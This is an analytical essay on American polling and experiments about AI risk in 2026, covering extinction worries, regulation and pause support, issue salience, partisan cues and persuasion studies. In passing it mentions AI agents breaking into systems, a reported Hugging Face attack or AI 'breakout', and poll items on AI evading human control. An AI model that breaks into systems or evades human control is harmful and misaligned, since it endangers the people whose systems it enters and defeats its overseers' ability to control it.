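People might also hide a view they think sounds unhinged. To check, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, not far above the 9% who said so themselves. A few respondents may have hidden this view, or people may have overestimated how worried others were.

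The largest effect of wording from that period came from a milder question, whether AI would do more good or harm. In a Monmouth University poll in January 2023, 9% expected more good. When Rethink Priorities asked a similar question in April, 48% did. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities thought might make people picture something hostile. Rethink Priorities also offered more gradations between good and harm, and its respondents came from an online pool whose members may like technology more than most people do. A change in public opinion is the least plausible explanation, since the polls were only three months apart.

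These results are out of date. People answered within weeks of GPT-4's release, before AI agents had broken into anyone's systems and before most of the public had used a chatbot. The 4% in particular is weak evidence of opinion in 2026. The evidence about method is still useful. Moving a question within the survey changed the answers very little, while changing its subject or the answer choices could change them a great deal.

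### Support for regulation, and who pays for the poll

Some of the most quoted polls on regulation come from groups that want more of it, such as the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults. A sceptic may reasonably suspect such groups of writing questions to get the answers they want. Polls by universities that aren't campaigning on the issue, such as Quinnipiac and Rutgers, provide a comparison. Rutgers' August 2026 results appear in *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

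| Pollster | Stricter option | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Formal review, as for new drugs | Light touch | 68% to 20% |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | Robust regulation | Opposed to it | 73% to 12% |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of AI's potential risks | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% to 25% |
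| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI development | Opposed to them | 86% to 9% |

Quinnipiac, which is independent, found the most support, so the majority does not appear only in the advocacy groups' polls. It also predates the alarm of September, since Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

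Sponsors seem to have more influence through the alternatives they offer respondents. Few people in Washington would defend the AI Policy Institute's "no regulation" option, which left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. The alternative was described as preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control. Rutgers gave the other side a better argument, innovation, and strict rules led by 34 points, compared with 70 in the AI Policy Institute's poll. When the AI Policy Institute offered a "light touch" option instead, the lead was 48 points. An advocate of light regulation could fairly object to the 78% support for strict rules, but would still have to explain the 59% support when the alternative was stronger.

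The AI Policy Institute also asked people to agree or disagree with three statements about control. 86% favoured a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, 84% wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control, and 82% said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they would control it. Campaigners are more likely to quote these figures than any others in the report, but they are probably the least informative, because the statements mentioned no drawbacks and an off switch sounds like something any machine should have.

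The AI Policy Institute defends its panel by citing a 2023 test in which it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word and got closely matching results. This is some reassurance about the respondents, but YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the two could share the same bias. Because both polls asked identical questions, the test can't show whether the questions themselves skewed the answers.

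Some pollsters brief people before asking them questions. The Future of Life Institute described "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI to its respondents and asked about both benefits and risks. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), based at the University of Maryland, gave people a longer briefing that included some experts' fears of uncontrollable AI and other experts' objections to those fears. A briefing makes people less likely to invent an opinion on the spot. But the poll then measures what Americans would think just after an explanation that most of them haven't had.

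### Stopping or slowing

Support for stopping AI development varies far more than support for regulating it. The Future of Life Institute found that 64% favoured an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. In Politico's September poll, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause, while 31% wanted them to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options two weeks later, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down.

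The last two polls were taken close together, so the difference in answer choices is the most likely explanation for the gap. Politico's poll didn't offer slowing down as an answer, and some people who wanted that presumably chose a pause. CBS News also found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A politician who read only Politico's result might think that half the country wanted a halt, when many of those people would accept much less.

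The AI Policy Institute's poll shows the same effect within a single sample. The institute asked about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Similarly, 57% would ban local data centres if the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% would if the alternative came with guardrails. The institute concluded that people were rejecting the absence of rules more than demanding a ban.

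YouGov had found much less movement in 2023, when it randomly gave people one of three questions about a six-month pause. A plain version got 57% support, one that quoted the fears in the letter got 61%, and one that added the critics' case got 60%. With only about 330 people per version, these differences could easily be chance. The original poll, which used the same wording as the second version, had found 69% support shortly after the letter appeared. That eight-point gap is harder to attribute to chance, so the news or the position of the question may have mattered more than the arguments in it. Rethink Priorities described the pause more neutrally and offered a middle answer, and found 51% in favour and 25% against.

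The results therefore depended heavily on which answers were offered and only slightly on both sides' arguments. This seems reasonable for people who generally prefer caution but have no settled view on how to achieve it. They will choose the cautious option in almost any pair, and if both options are cautious, they will usually choose the milder one.

### What people would give up

Quinnipiac's 86% is impressive because the question mentioned a drawback, slower AI development, though many respondents may not have seen it as one. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll published a week later, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. People who think AI is developing too fast have a second reason to say yes when the question includes "even if it slows down AI development".

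More people recognise falling behind another country as a drawback. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico as saying that Americans were "split" on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk. Sputnik reports that 43% would accept this for the sake of safer systems, while 37% would rather take the risk and keep the lead. Sputnik is a Russian state agency with its own interest in how Americans feel about technological leadership, but its numbers fit Politico's description, and its other figures from the poll match those in The Express Tribune.

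The best comparison is within that poll, because the same people answered both questions. A pause led by 17 points (48% to 31%) when the alternative was to continue developing AI for its benefits, but caution led by only 6 when it might mean the United States losing its position. The questions differed in other ways too, so the mention of rival countries may not account for all 11 points of the difference. To isolate its effect, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of a sample the same question, mentioning rival countries to only one half.

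Quinnipiac asked about a rule for companies, while Politico asked about a sacrifice by the country, so the gap between Quinnipiac's 86% and Politico's 43% does not show that fear of China halves support for safety. A person can want independent standards, doubt that they would make the United States lose its lead, and still refuse to give up that lead for the sake of safety.

AP-NORC asked about the two goals separately. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Ratings like these let people call everything important because they don't have to choose, but they suggest that far more people care strongly about control than about competing with China. Even so, only 43% in Politico's poll would accept falling behind, perhaps because losing a lead sounds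 bad even to people who don't rate competing as very important.

Politico's question also describes a country that slows down while others carry on. Few of the proposals from September 2026 call for a unilateral slowdown, and Amodei's ends with international agreements. The AI Policy Institute found 55% support and 26% opposition for coordinating safety standards with allies, which is a step towards such agreements but leaves out China. Someone who tells Politico that the United States must not fall behind could consistently support a slowdown that China had joined, but neither figure shows how many people would.

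## How much the danger matters to voters, and who doubts it

A voter can want AI slowed down, or even expect it to end humanity, and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. Polls on concern and regulation don't measure salience, which is an issue's importance relative to other issues. Salience matters because politicians have less to fear from an opinion that decides few votes.

The oldest way to measure how much an issue matters to voters is to ask an open-ended question. Since the 1930s, Gallup has asked Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. Gallup doesn't suggest answers, so a mention of AI is good evidence that the person was already thinking about it. But most people name only one or two problems, so an issue that everybody ranked fourth would score close to zero.

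Other pollsters show people a list of issues and let them pick a few, so the result depends on how many they can pick. If the list had 20 issues and people chose at random, each issue would be chosen by 10% of people with two picks and 25% with five. So a pollster who asks for two issues will nearly always find fewer people choosing AI than one who asks for five.

Pairwise comparison avoids some of this. The pollster shows each person two issues, asks which matters more, and repeats this with many different pairs. An analyst then gives every issue a score, chosen so that the chance of people picking issue A over issue B is close to *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are their scores. If inflation scored 4 and AI scored 1, people would pick inflation over AI about 80% of the time. This method can rank issues that hardly anyone puts first, but it also makes people choose between two issues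 they may not care about.

### Expecting extinction without ranking it

In The Argument's poll, where 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, only 6% put AI among their two top issues, as Jain reports. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | AI in top two | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
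| **Extinction likely** | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| **Not likely, or unsure** | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| **Total** | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of those who expected extinction (2 ÷ 27) ranked AI in their top two issues, compared with 6% of all voters. Expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether people treated AI as a leading political issue.

The comparison is uncertain because the 2% is a small difference between two rounded numbers. The 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% from 24.5% to 25.5%. The overlap could therefore be between 1% and 3% of voters, or 4% to 11% of those who expected extinction. That group could be anywhere from half as likely to three times as likely as other voters to rank AI highly. The 2% also represents only about 60 of the 3,008 people polled, so chance adds to the uncertainty. The rounding doesn't affect the main result, which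 is that roughly nine in ten or more of those who expected extinction left AI out of their top two.

Jain's headline claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong. Someone who could pick only two issues may care a great deal about AI and still choose the cost of living and health care. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He and his colleagues point out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

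Other possible explanations are that some people had no settled view or had a distant date in mind, and that others see nothing they or a politician could do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the film *Terminator* in an interview for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. A pollster could find out which explanation is most common by asking people who expect extinction why they ranked something else higher.

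### From 22nd place to the midterms

In September 2026 the Democratic pollster David Shor ranked AI 22nd among voters' most important issues. A rank doesn't show how far apart issues are, though, and Hashim and colleagues quote Shor as saying that AI was "approximately tied" with crime, which politicians often campaign on.

AI was also rising. Navigator Research, a polling group that advises progressives on their messages, repeatedly asked Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the share who chose AI:

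| December 2025 | August 2026 | September 2026 | Early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 11% | 16% | 21% |

No other issue in the survey grew as much during the year. Most of the increase came after August, so Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay may have drawn attention to AI, but disputes over data centres and the approaching election could also have done so. In October AI was level with crime and taxes, much as Shor had found. It was still far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

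People who chose AI from Navigator's list may have had concerns other than extinction in mind. When the group asked which aspects of AI concerned people most, 44% put safety and security in their top two, compared with 35% each for the economy and the effects on society. The safety and security answer covered scams, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as well as a threat to humanity. The rise from 7% to 21% therefore shows that AI as a whole matters more to voters than it did, and existential risk by itself probably matters much less to them.

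Two polls from around the election show why a large majority is a poor guide to how much an issue matters to voters. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) covers 3,000 people who voted in the midterms on 3 November. Respondents chose between a progressive and a conservative position on each of more than a dozen subjects. More regulation of AI's risks led by 48 points, and the progressive position on health care led by 36. Yet a month earlier, about twice as many Americans had put health care in their top five issues as had put AI there. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found in September that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, but many of them could still have voted for such a candidate's opponent for other reasons.

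Voters also had trouble connecting AI with a party. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 42% thought Democrats would handle AI better and 29% chose Republicans. The remaining 29% saw no difference or gave no opinion, the highest share for any of the seven issues in the poll, compared with 9% for immigration. Voters who can't tell which party would handle an issue better have little reason to choose a party because of it.

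### Who is not worried

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 25% of adults were not concerned that AI might threaten human survival, including 11% who were not concerned at all. The best detailed description of unworried people comes from the pollster's March survey of 1,397 adults, which asked a broader question about how concerned people were about AI. Quinnipiac University found that 18% were "not so concerned" or "not concerned at all":

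| Group, March 2026 | Not concerned about AI | Very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 20% | 28% |
| Independents | 19% | 42% |
| Democrats | 11% | 49% |
| Men | 25% | 32% |
| Women | 12% | 44% |
| Four-year college degree | 14% | 39% |
| No four-year degree | 20% | 38% |
| Say they know a great deal about AI | 21% | 50% |
| Say they know hardly anything about AI | 26% | 31% |

Men were about twice as likely as women to be unconcerned, and the gap is probably not due to sampling error. Republicans and Democrats differed more in how strongly they felt than in whether they were concerned. Among Republicans, 78% were at least somewhat concerned, but they were far less likely than Democrats to be very concerned. People who doubt the danger of extinction may be a different mix of people from those unconcerned in this poll, since someone worried only about jobs would count as concerned.

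In March, YouGov asked a question closer to extinction, though it covered any technology, not just AI. Among Democrats, 46% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 37% of Republicans. Among people who had worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned and 51% were not, compared with 41% and 45% of all Americans. Industry experience was therefore linked more to having an opinion than to being concerned or unconcerned.

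The link between age and concern is less clear. In Quinnipiac's March poll, between 16% and 23% of each generation were unconcerned, and differences that small could be chance. Young people were more worried on other questions. In a summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. This fits the 2023 finding that young adults were more concerned about AI ending the human race. The Annenberg result is weaker evidence about extinction, though, because older people may just have less to lose from changes to the job market.

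People who use AI a lot are more hopeful about it. Navigator found that 40% of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious and 26% more anxious than hopeful. Among people who used it rarely or never, 11% were more hopeful and 58% more anxious. But familiarity may not be what makes users hopeful, since people who dislike AI have a reason to avoid it. Young adults also use AI more than older adults but tend to be more pessimistic about it, and in Quinnipiac's poll the people who said they knew the most about AI were the most likely to be very concerned.

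YouGov (2026) found that very liberal Americans were more likely than very conservative ones to have tried AI (71% to 61%) but less likely to use it regularly (18% to 28%), so some of the optimism of regular users may reflect their politics. Despite that optimism, 62% of the frequent users Navigator surveyed wanted more regulation.

These differences leave most of the variation in concern unexplained. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that builds tools for better reasoning, tested how well demographics predicted Americans' concern about AI. Its model accounted for 8% of the variation in concern scores, so using it to guess a person's score would give errors only about 4% smaller than guessing the average every time (1 − √0.92). Women and spiritual people were slightly more concerned, while political alignment had no significant overall effect. Sceptics are slightly more likely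 than other people to be Republican men who use AI often, but many such men are worried.

### Distrusted leaders, believable warnings

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 45% had no trust in them at all, 29% answered "not so much", and only 3% had a lot. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), large majorities thought companies encouraged people to use AI to gain power and replace workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies also wanted to advance science and medicine or make tasks easier.

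Hashim and colleagues cite a September poll in which 60% of the electorate, and 65% of swing voters, thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". The 74% figure for distrust of AI leaders comes from a different poll, but the two add up to well over 100%, so many Americans probably distrust the leaders and still believe their warnings. This is reasonable, since people tend to believe a car dealer who admits the brakes are faulty, even if they distrust the dealer's praise of the car.

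Sacks's kind of doubt about the motives behind the warnings therefore seems to be a minority view, even though general distrust of the industry is very common. It may be more widespread on the right. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the research firm Engagious tested the message that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. But people supported the firm's proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, so campaigners may not need to persuade people of the danger to get support for rules.

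Distrust of people may also help explain why more of Quinnipiac's respondents in September feared people misusing AI than feared AI acting by itself. Only 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity. The question asked which of the two worried them more, so the answers don't show how many people think loss of control is impossible. But they suggest that people will be more receptive to a warning about criminals or governments using AI than to one about AI acting by itself.

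### What changed in 2026

The news from July to September might have been expected to make Americans much gloomier about AI. Polls that repeated the same question mostly show smaller changes than that, with a few large exceptions:

| Pollster and answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
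| Annenberg: AI's effect on the United States will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg: government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg: oppose new data centres in own area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Navigator: want more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |
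| YouGov: liberals concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| YouGov: conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |

Quinnipiac's figure rose by 11 points in the year before March and then barely moved, even though the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation both came in the second half of 2026. The question was about daily life, so people could easily have become afraid of extinction without changing their answers.

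Annenberg's results are especially useful because 1,241 people answered both surveys, which makes it less likely that changes reflect differences in who took part. Opposition to data centres rose by about 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 17. The changes in people's expectations of AI and in support for regulation were small enough to be due to chance. Both surveys came before the September warnings, so they cannot measure the effect of those warnings, but they show that people can turn against data centres near their homes without becoming more pessimistic about AI.

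Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern about AI in daily life has grown over the years, that worry among young adults has kept rising, and that more people fear job losses. Pew conducted the survey in June, so the September alarm can't explain these increases either.

Answers to Navigator's question about priorities changed more during the year than answers to most questions about what people thought of AI. Americans who already disliked AI seem to have started to see it as a matter for Congress. If so, the warnings and the data-centre disputes did more to change how much people's opinions of AI mattered to them than to change the opinions themselves, though the polls aren't matched closely enough to be sure.

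YouGov's figures suggest a different pattern for extinction in particular, because liberals became much more worried about it. The two polls were more than three years apart, so they can't show how much of the 19-point rise came in 2026. They do show that liberals and conservatives, who once agreed on the subject, are now divided.

### Did Republicans follow the president?

In political science, an elite cue is a signal from a prominent figure that people use to form an opinion. Trump's "hoax" posts of 14 September were a highly visible one. If Republicans followed the cue, their concern should have dropped soon afterwards.

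The poll *Trump and AI* (2026) questioned 1,007 likely voters over the following two days. Among Republicans, 73% prioritised safety in AI and 18% prioritised innovation. Although 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% weren't sure. So most Republicans had not adopted his priorities by then. But many people may not yet have heard about the posts, and it is easy to choose "safety" when the question mentions no drawbacks.

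Later polls found a gap between the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" on 18–21 September. The following week, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC (2026) that AI was developing too fast. That gap is much larger than the sampling error, which is under five points for each party's figure.

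Neither result shows that the posts caused the gap. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Democrats were already 21 points more likely than Republicans to be very concerned about AI. In YouGov's polls, liberals became more worried between 2023 and 2026, while the figures for conservatives were almost the same in both years. Conservatives' worry could still have risen briefly before the posts and fallen afterwards, since YouGov's two readings would have missed such a change. To detect an effect, a pollster would have to compare Republicans' answers to the same question just before and just after 14 September.

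There is no sign that Republicans turned against regulation. In Annenberg's surveys, the share who thought the government had done too little rose from 53% to 58% between winter and summer, although that could be chance. In October, 61% of Republicans told Navigator that they wanted more regulation. The questions differed, so the two pollsters' figures don't form a trend, but majorities both before and after the posts are hard to reconcile with a large change in opinion.

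One reason may be that Republicans were hearing several cues at once. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Susan Collins called for a balance between AI's promise and its risks, and that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, urged the party to give the issue more attention. Opinions on AI were also not yet firmly tied to party loyalty, so they could still shift if the president kept repeating his message. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), people judged whether Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have handled eight issues better than he had. Democrats and Republicans were 65 points apart on AI regulation, a very large gap but the smallest of the eight. In each party, 22% thought she would have done about the same on AI regulation, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration.

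### Other countries

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew asked adults in 25 countries how they felt about its growing use in daily life. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea and a median of 34% across all the countries surveyed.

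These answers cover everything from jobs to fake videos, so they don't measure belief in extinction. People could also say they were equally concerned and excited, and many did. A low score in South Korea therefore doesn't mean that South Koreans agree with LeCun. Still, the range between countries is wide enough that American polls may not describe opinion elsewhere.

The survey came before the events of 2026. In September, after a week of warnings about AI, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that concern was growing in Britain too. Trump's posts and the midterms can't easily explain that growth, although British voters did see many of the same warnings.

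## Experiments on warnings, dismissals and ridicule

Polls can't show whether Coxon's resignation or Trump's posts changed anyone's mind, because people who followed the news differ in many ways from people who didn't. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning some people to read a warning and others to read something else. On average, the groups are then alike in age, politics and temperament, and in traits nobody has measured. Any difference in their answers afterwards is due to either what they read or chance.

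Chance can still produce large differences between groups. If researchers split 1,000 people into two equal groups, and about half of each group gives some answer, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points (1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/500)), twice the margin for the whole sample. In YouGov's 2023 test of three questions about a pause, the margin on the difference between two groups was nearly 8 points.

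### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through the online platform Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the prose similar across groups.

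Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them were false, about three would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so the researchers adjusted the *p*-values upwards.

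| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
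| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven figures for present harms is negative, though all of them should be if extinction headlines distracted people from those harms. The negative figure, from May, barely missed the threshold, so a critic could fairly cite it. But the June experiment, which asked more people and had each of them rate every statement instead of one per category, found a small difference in the opposite direction. The headlines did make AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but people still rated present harms as more likely.

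This is good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't make people worry less about AI's other dangers. It is weaker evidence about priorities, because people could rate every danger as serious. The control group read nothing about AI, so some of the small increases could come from having just thought about the subject. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from seeing years of news coverage.

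The distraction argument is more plausible when applied to editors and lawmakers, who have limited space and time. A parliamentary committee that spends its hearings on superintelligence has fewer left for hiring software, however worried voters are about both. Kayser-Bril's complaint about the EU's AI Act is of this kind, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't refute it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that their result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding and regulatory attention.

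*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the claims that the extinction debate distracts the public and politicians from present harms "largely unsupported", since attention to those harms has held steady or grown alongside the debate. But it might have grown faster without the debate. Researchers can't randomly assign which parliaments see news about extinction risk, so they would have to compare hearings, articles and grants before and after events such as the 2023 statement, and account for other changes over the same period.

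### Which warnings change people's minds

Arguments for AI risk seem to change most people's estimates very little. In 2024 AI Impacts asked about 500 Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or disempowerment, showed each one of eleven arguments, and asked again. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that 65% gave the same answer, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and that the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. People found it about as compelling as the real arguments, so some of the change in estimates was probably noise.

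The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, did worst. Participants read that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%". The median participant had already said 11%, so the experts' lower figure may have pulled answers down, as one reader of the results suggested. The ranking could also be due to chance, since AI Impacts had only about 45 people per argument in what it called a "small and scrappy" survey.

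*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a similar test on AI experts. They were randomly assigned to read a passage by Stuart Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. The warnings produced only small and inconclusive changes. Experts have presumably already heard the main arguments, so they would have less reason to change their minds.

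An event at Harvard in March 2026, with a talk and a two-sided conversation about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, fits that explanation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered the same questions before and after. Among newcomers to the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. There was no control group, and 93% of the audience already thought the danger should be a global priority, so a similar event might change the views of an ordinary audience much less.

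*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) looked for the messages most likely to make Americans act, for example by signing a petition. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 people. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked first on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

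Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find an AI takeover too remote from their own lives. The message test didn't examine those explanations, though they may be right. It also measured only preferences among messages, so the extinction messages could have come last and still persuaded people. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction, and one message can lower a theme's overall result, as a line about an AI therapist did for the mental-health theme.

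The test took place in October 2025, before any widely reported AI breakout. A real incident may make extinction seem less remote. Engagious ran focus groups in which people turned a dial to rate a script as they listened. In July 2026, the chief executives' warnings failed to convince conservatives. In August, the firm told the story of the Hugging Face attack instead and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

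A story about an incident could work better than a famous name because listeners don't have to trust the person giving the warning. But listeners weren't randomly assigned to scripts. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the attack may not explain all of the improvement.

### Reassurance, and how long effects last

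Optimistic messages about AI can also weaken support for regulating it, at least for a while. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly varied the content and source of messages that 2,142 Americans saw about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. The experiment was not about extinction.

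In the first round of the AI Impacts survey, each argument for risk came with a list of counterarguments. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates of the risk, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. If people were equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would happen only about one time in 80. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose slightly overall. People weren't randomly assigned to the rounds, but the reversal suggests that a few plain objections can outweigh a warning. In YouGov's test, by contrast, adding the critics' case hardly affected support for a pause, perhaps because people can want a pause without thinking extinction likely.

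All these tests measured opinions soon after people saw the message. The best guide to how long such effects last comes from research on other subjects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI system or a human tried to change people's attitudes in a written conversation. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants about their attitudes again. The AI system's effect had shrunk to 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

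If Hoes and Gilardi's quarter-point effect faded at the same rate, less than 0.04 of a point would remain. One article about extinction therefore probably has little lasting effect on its readers' views. But people who followed the news in September 2026 saw the warning repeatedly, and no experiment on AI risk has reproduced such exposure.

### Testing the president's influence

Researchers could test elite cues by telling a random half of a sample that Trump calls the danger a hoax, then comparing Republicans' answers in the two halves. No published experiment appears to have done this for extinction risk. A good one would also show a third group the same claim without Trump's name. If that version changed Republicans' answers just as much, the effect would come from the claim rather than from Trump.

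The existing evidence on parties is indirect. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveyed Germans and Americans and found that Green and Democratic supporters were more likely than others to favour four kinds of moderation of AI systems, in line with their party leaders' arguments. These supporters may have learned this view from their leaders or chosen a party whose values they already shared, and only random assignment could separate the two explanations.

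Trump's cue may have had more influence than a cue on an older issue would have. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of US legislators, found broad support from both parties in the early period of AI policy and attributed it partly to the lack of established partisan cues.

A registered experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, was due to run from 21 August to 1 November 2026, so Trump's posts came in the middle of it. Participants reflect on part of their identity, such as their economic position, and then divide $100 among organisations that deal with different effects of AI. The results could show whether identity shapes people's concerns about AI, but not the effect of a leader's opinion, because the treatment doesn't include one.

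### What ridicule does to an audience

Psychologists have studied ridicule for decades, mostly on topics unrelated to AI. In *Is It You or Is It Me?*, Janes and Olson describe two experiments they published in 2000 on what they call "jeer pressure". In one, participants watched one of three eight-minute videos, in which a comedian mocked another person, mocked himself, or told jokes with no target. They then rated cartoons on a sheet that already showed fake ratings attributed to earlier participants. Those who had seen another person mocked gave ratings closer to the fake ones than the other groups did.

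They also behaved more cautiously in a ring-toss game, standing either very close to the peg, where it was hard to fail, or so far away that failure was excusable. A second experiment, with a video about changing a bicycle tyre, produced the same pattern. Viewers of the mockery were also quicker to recognise words such as "humiliated", which suggests that they were thinking about rejection. Thoughts of rejection statistically accounted for the fear of failure but not for the conformity. Janes and Olson suspect that people conformed because they didn't want to stand out.

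Whether this pressure makes people sound more or less worried about AI depends on what they think others believe. Viewers who assume that most people find the idea of extinction laughable may keep their fears to themselves, while those who have seen polls in which most Americans are concerned might sound more worried to fit in. The experiments also measured behaviour in front of researchers, so mockery could silence people without changing what they believe.

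Amazon's Super Bowl advertisement doesn't fit jeer pressure well, because Hemsworth plays himself and willingly makes fun of himself. In both experiments, people who watched self-mockery conformed no more than the control group. Trump's posts about robots marching into cities are closer to the kind of ridicule that had an effect, since he was laughing at other people.

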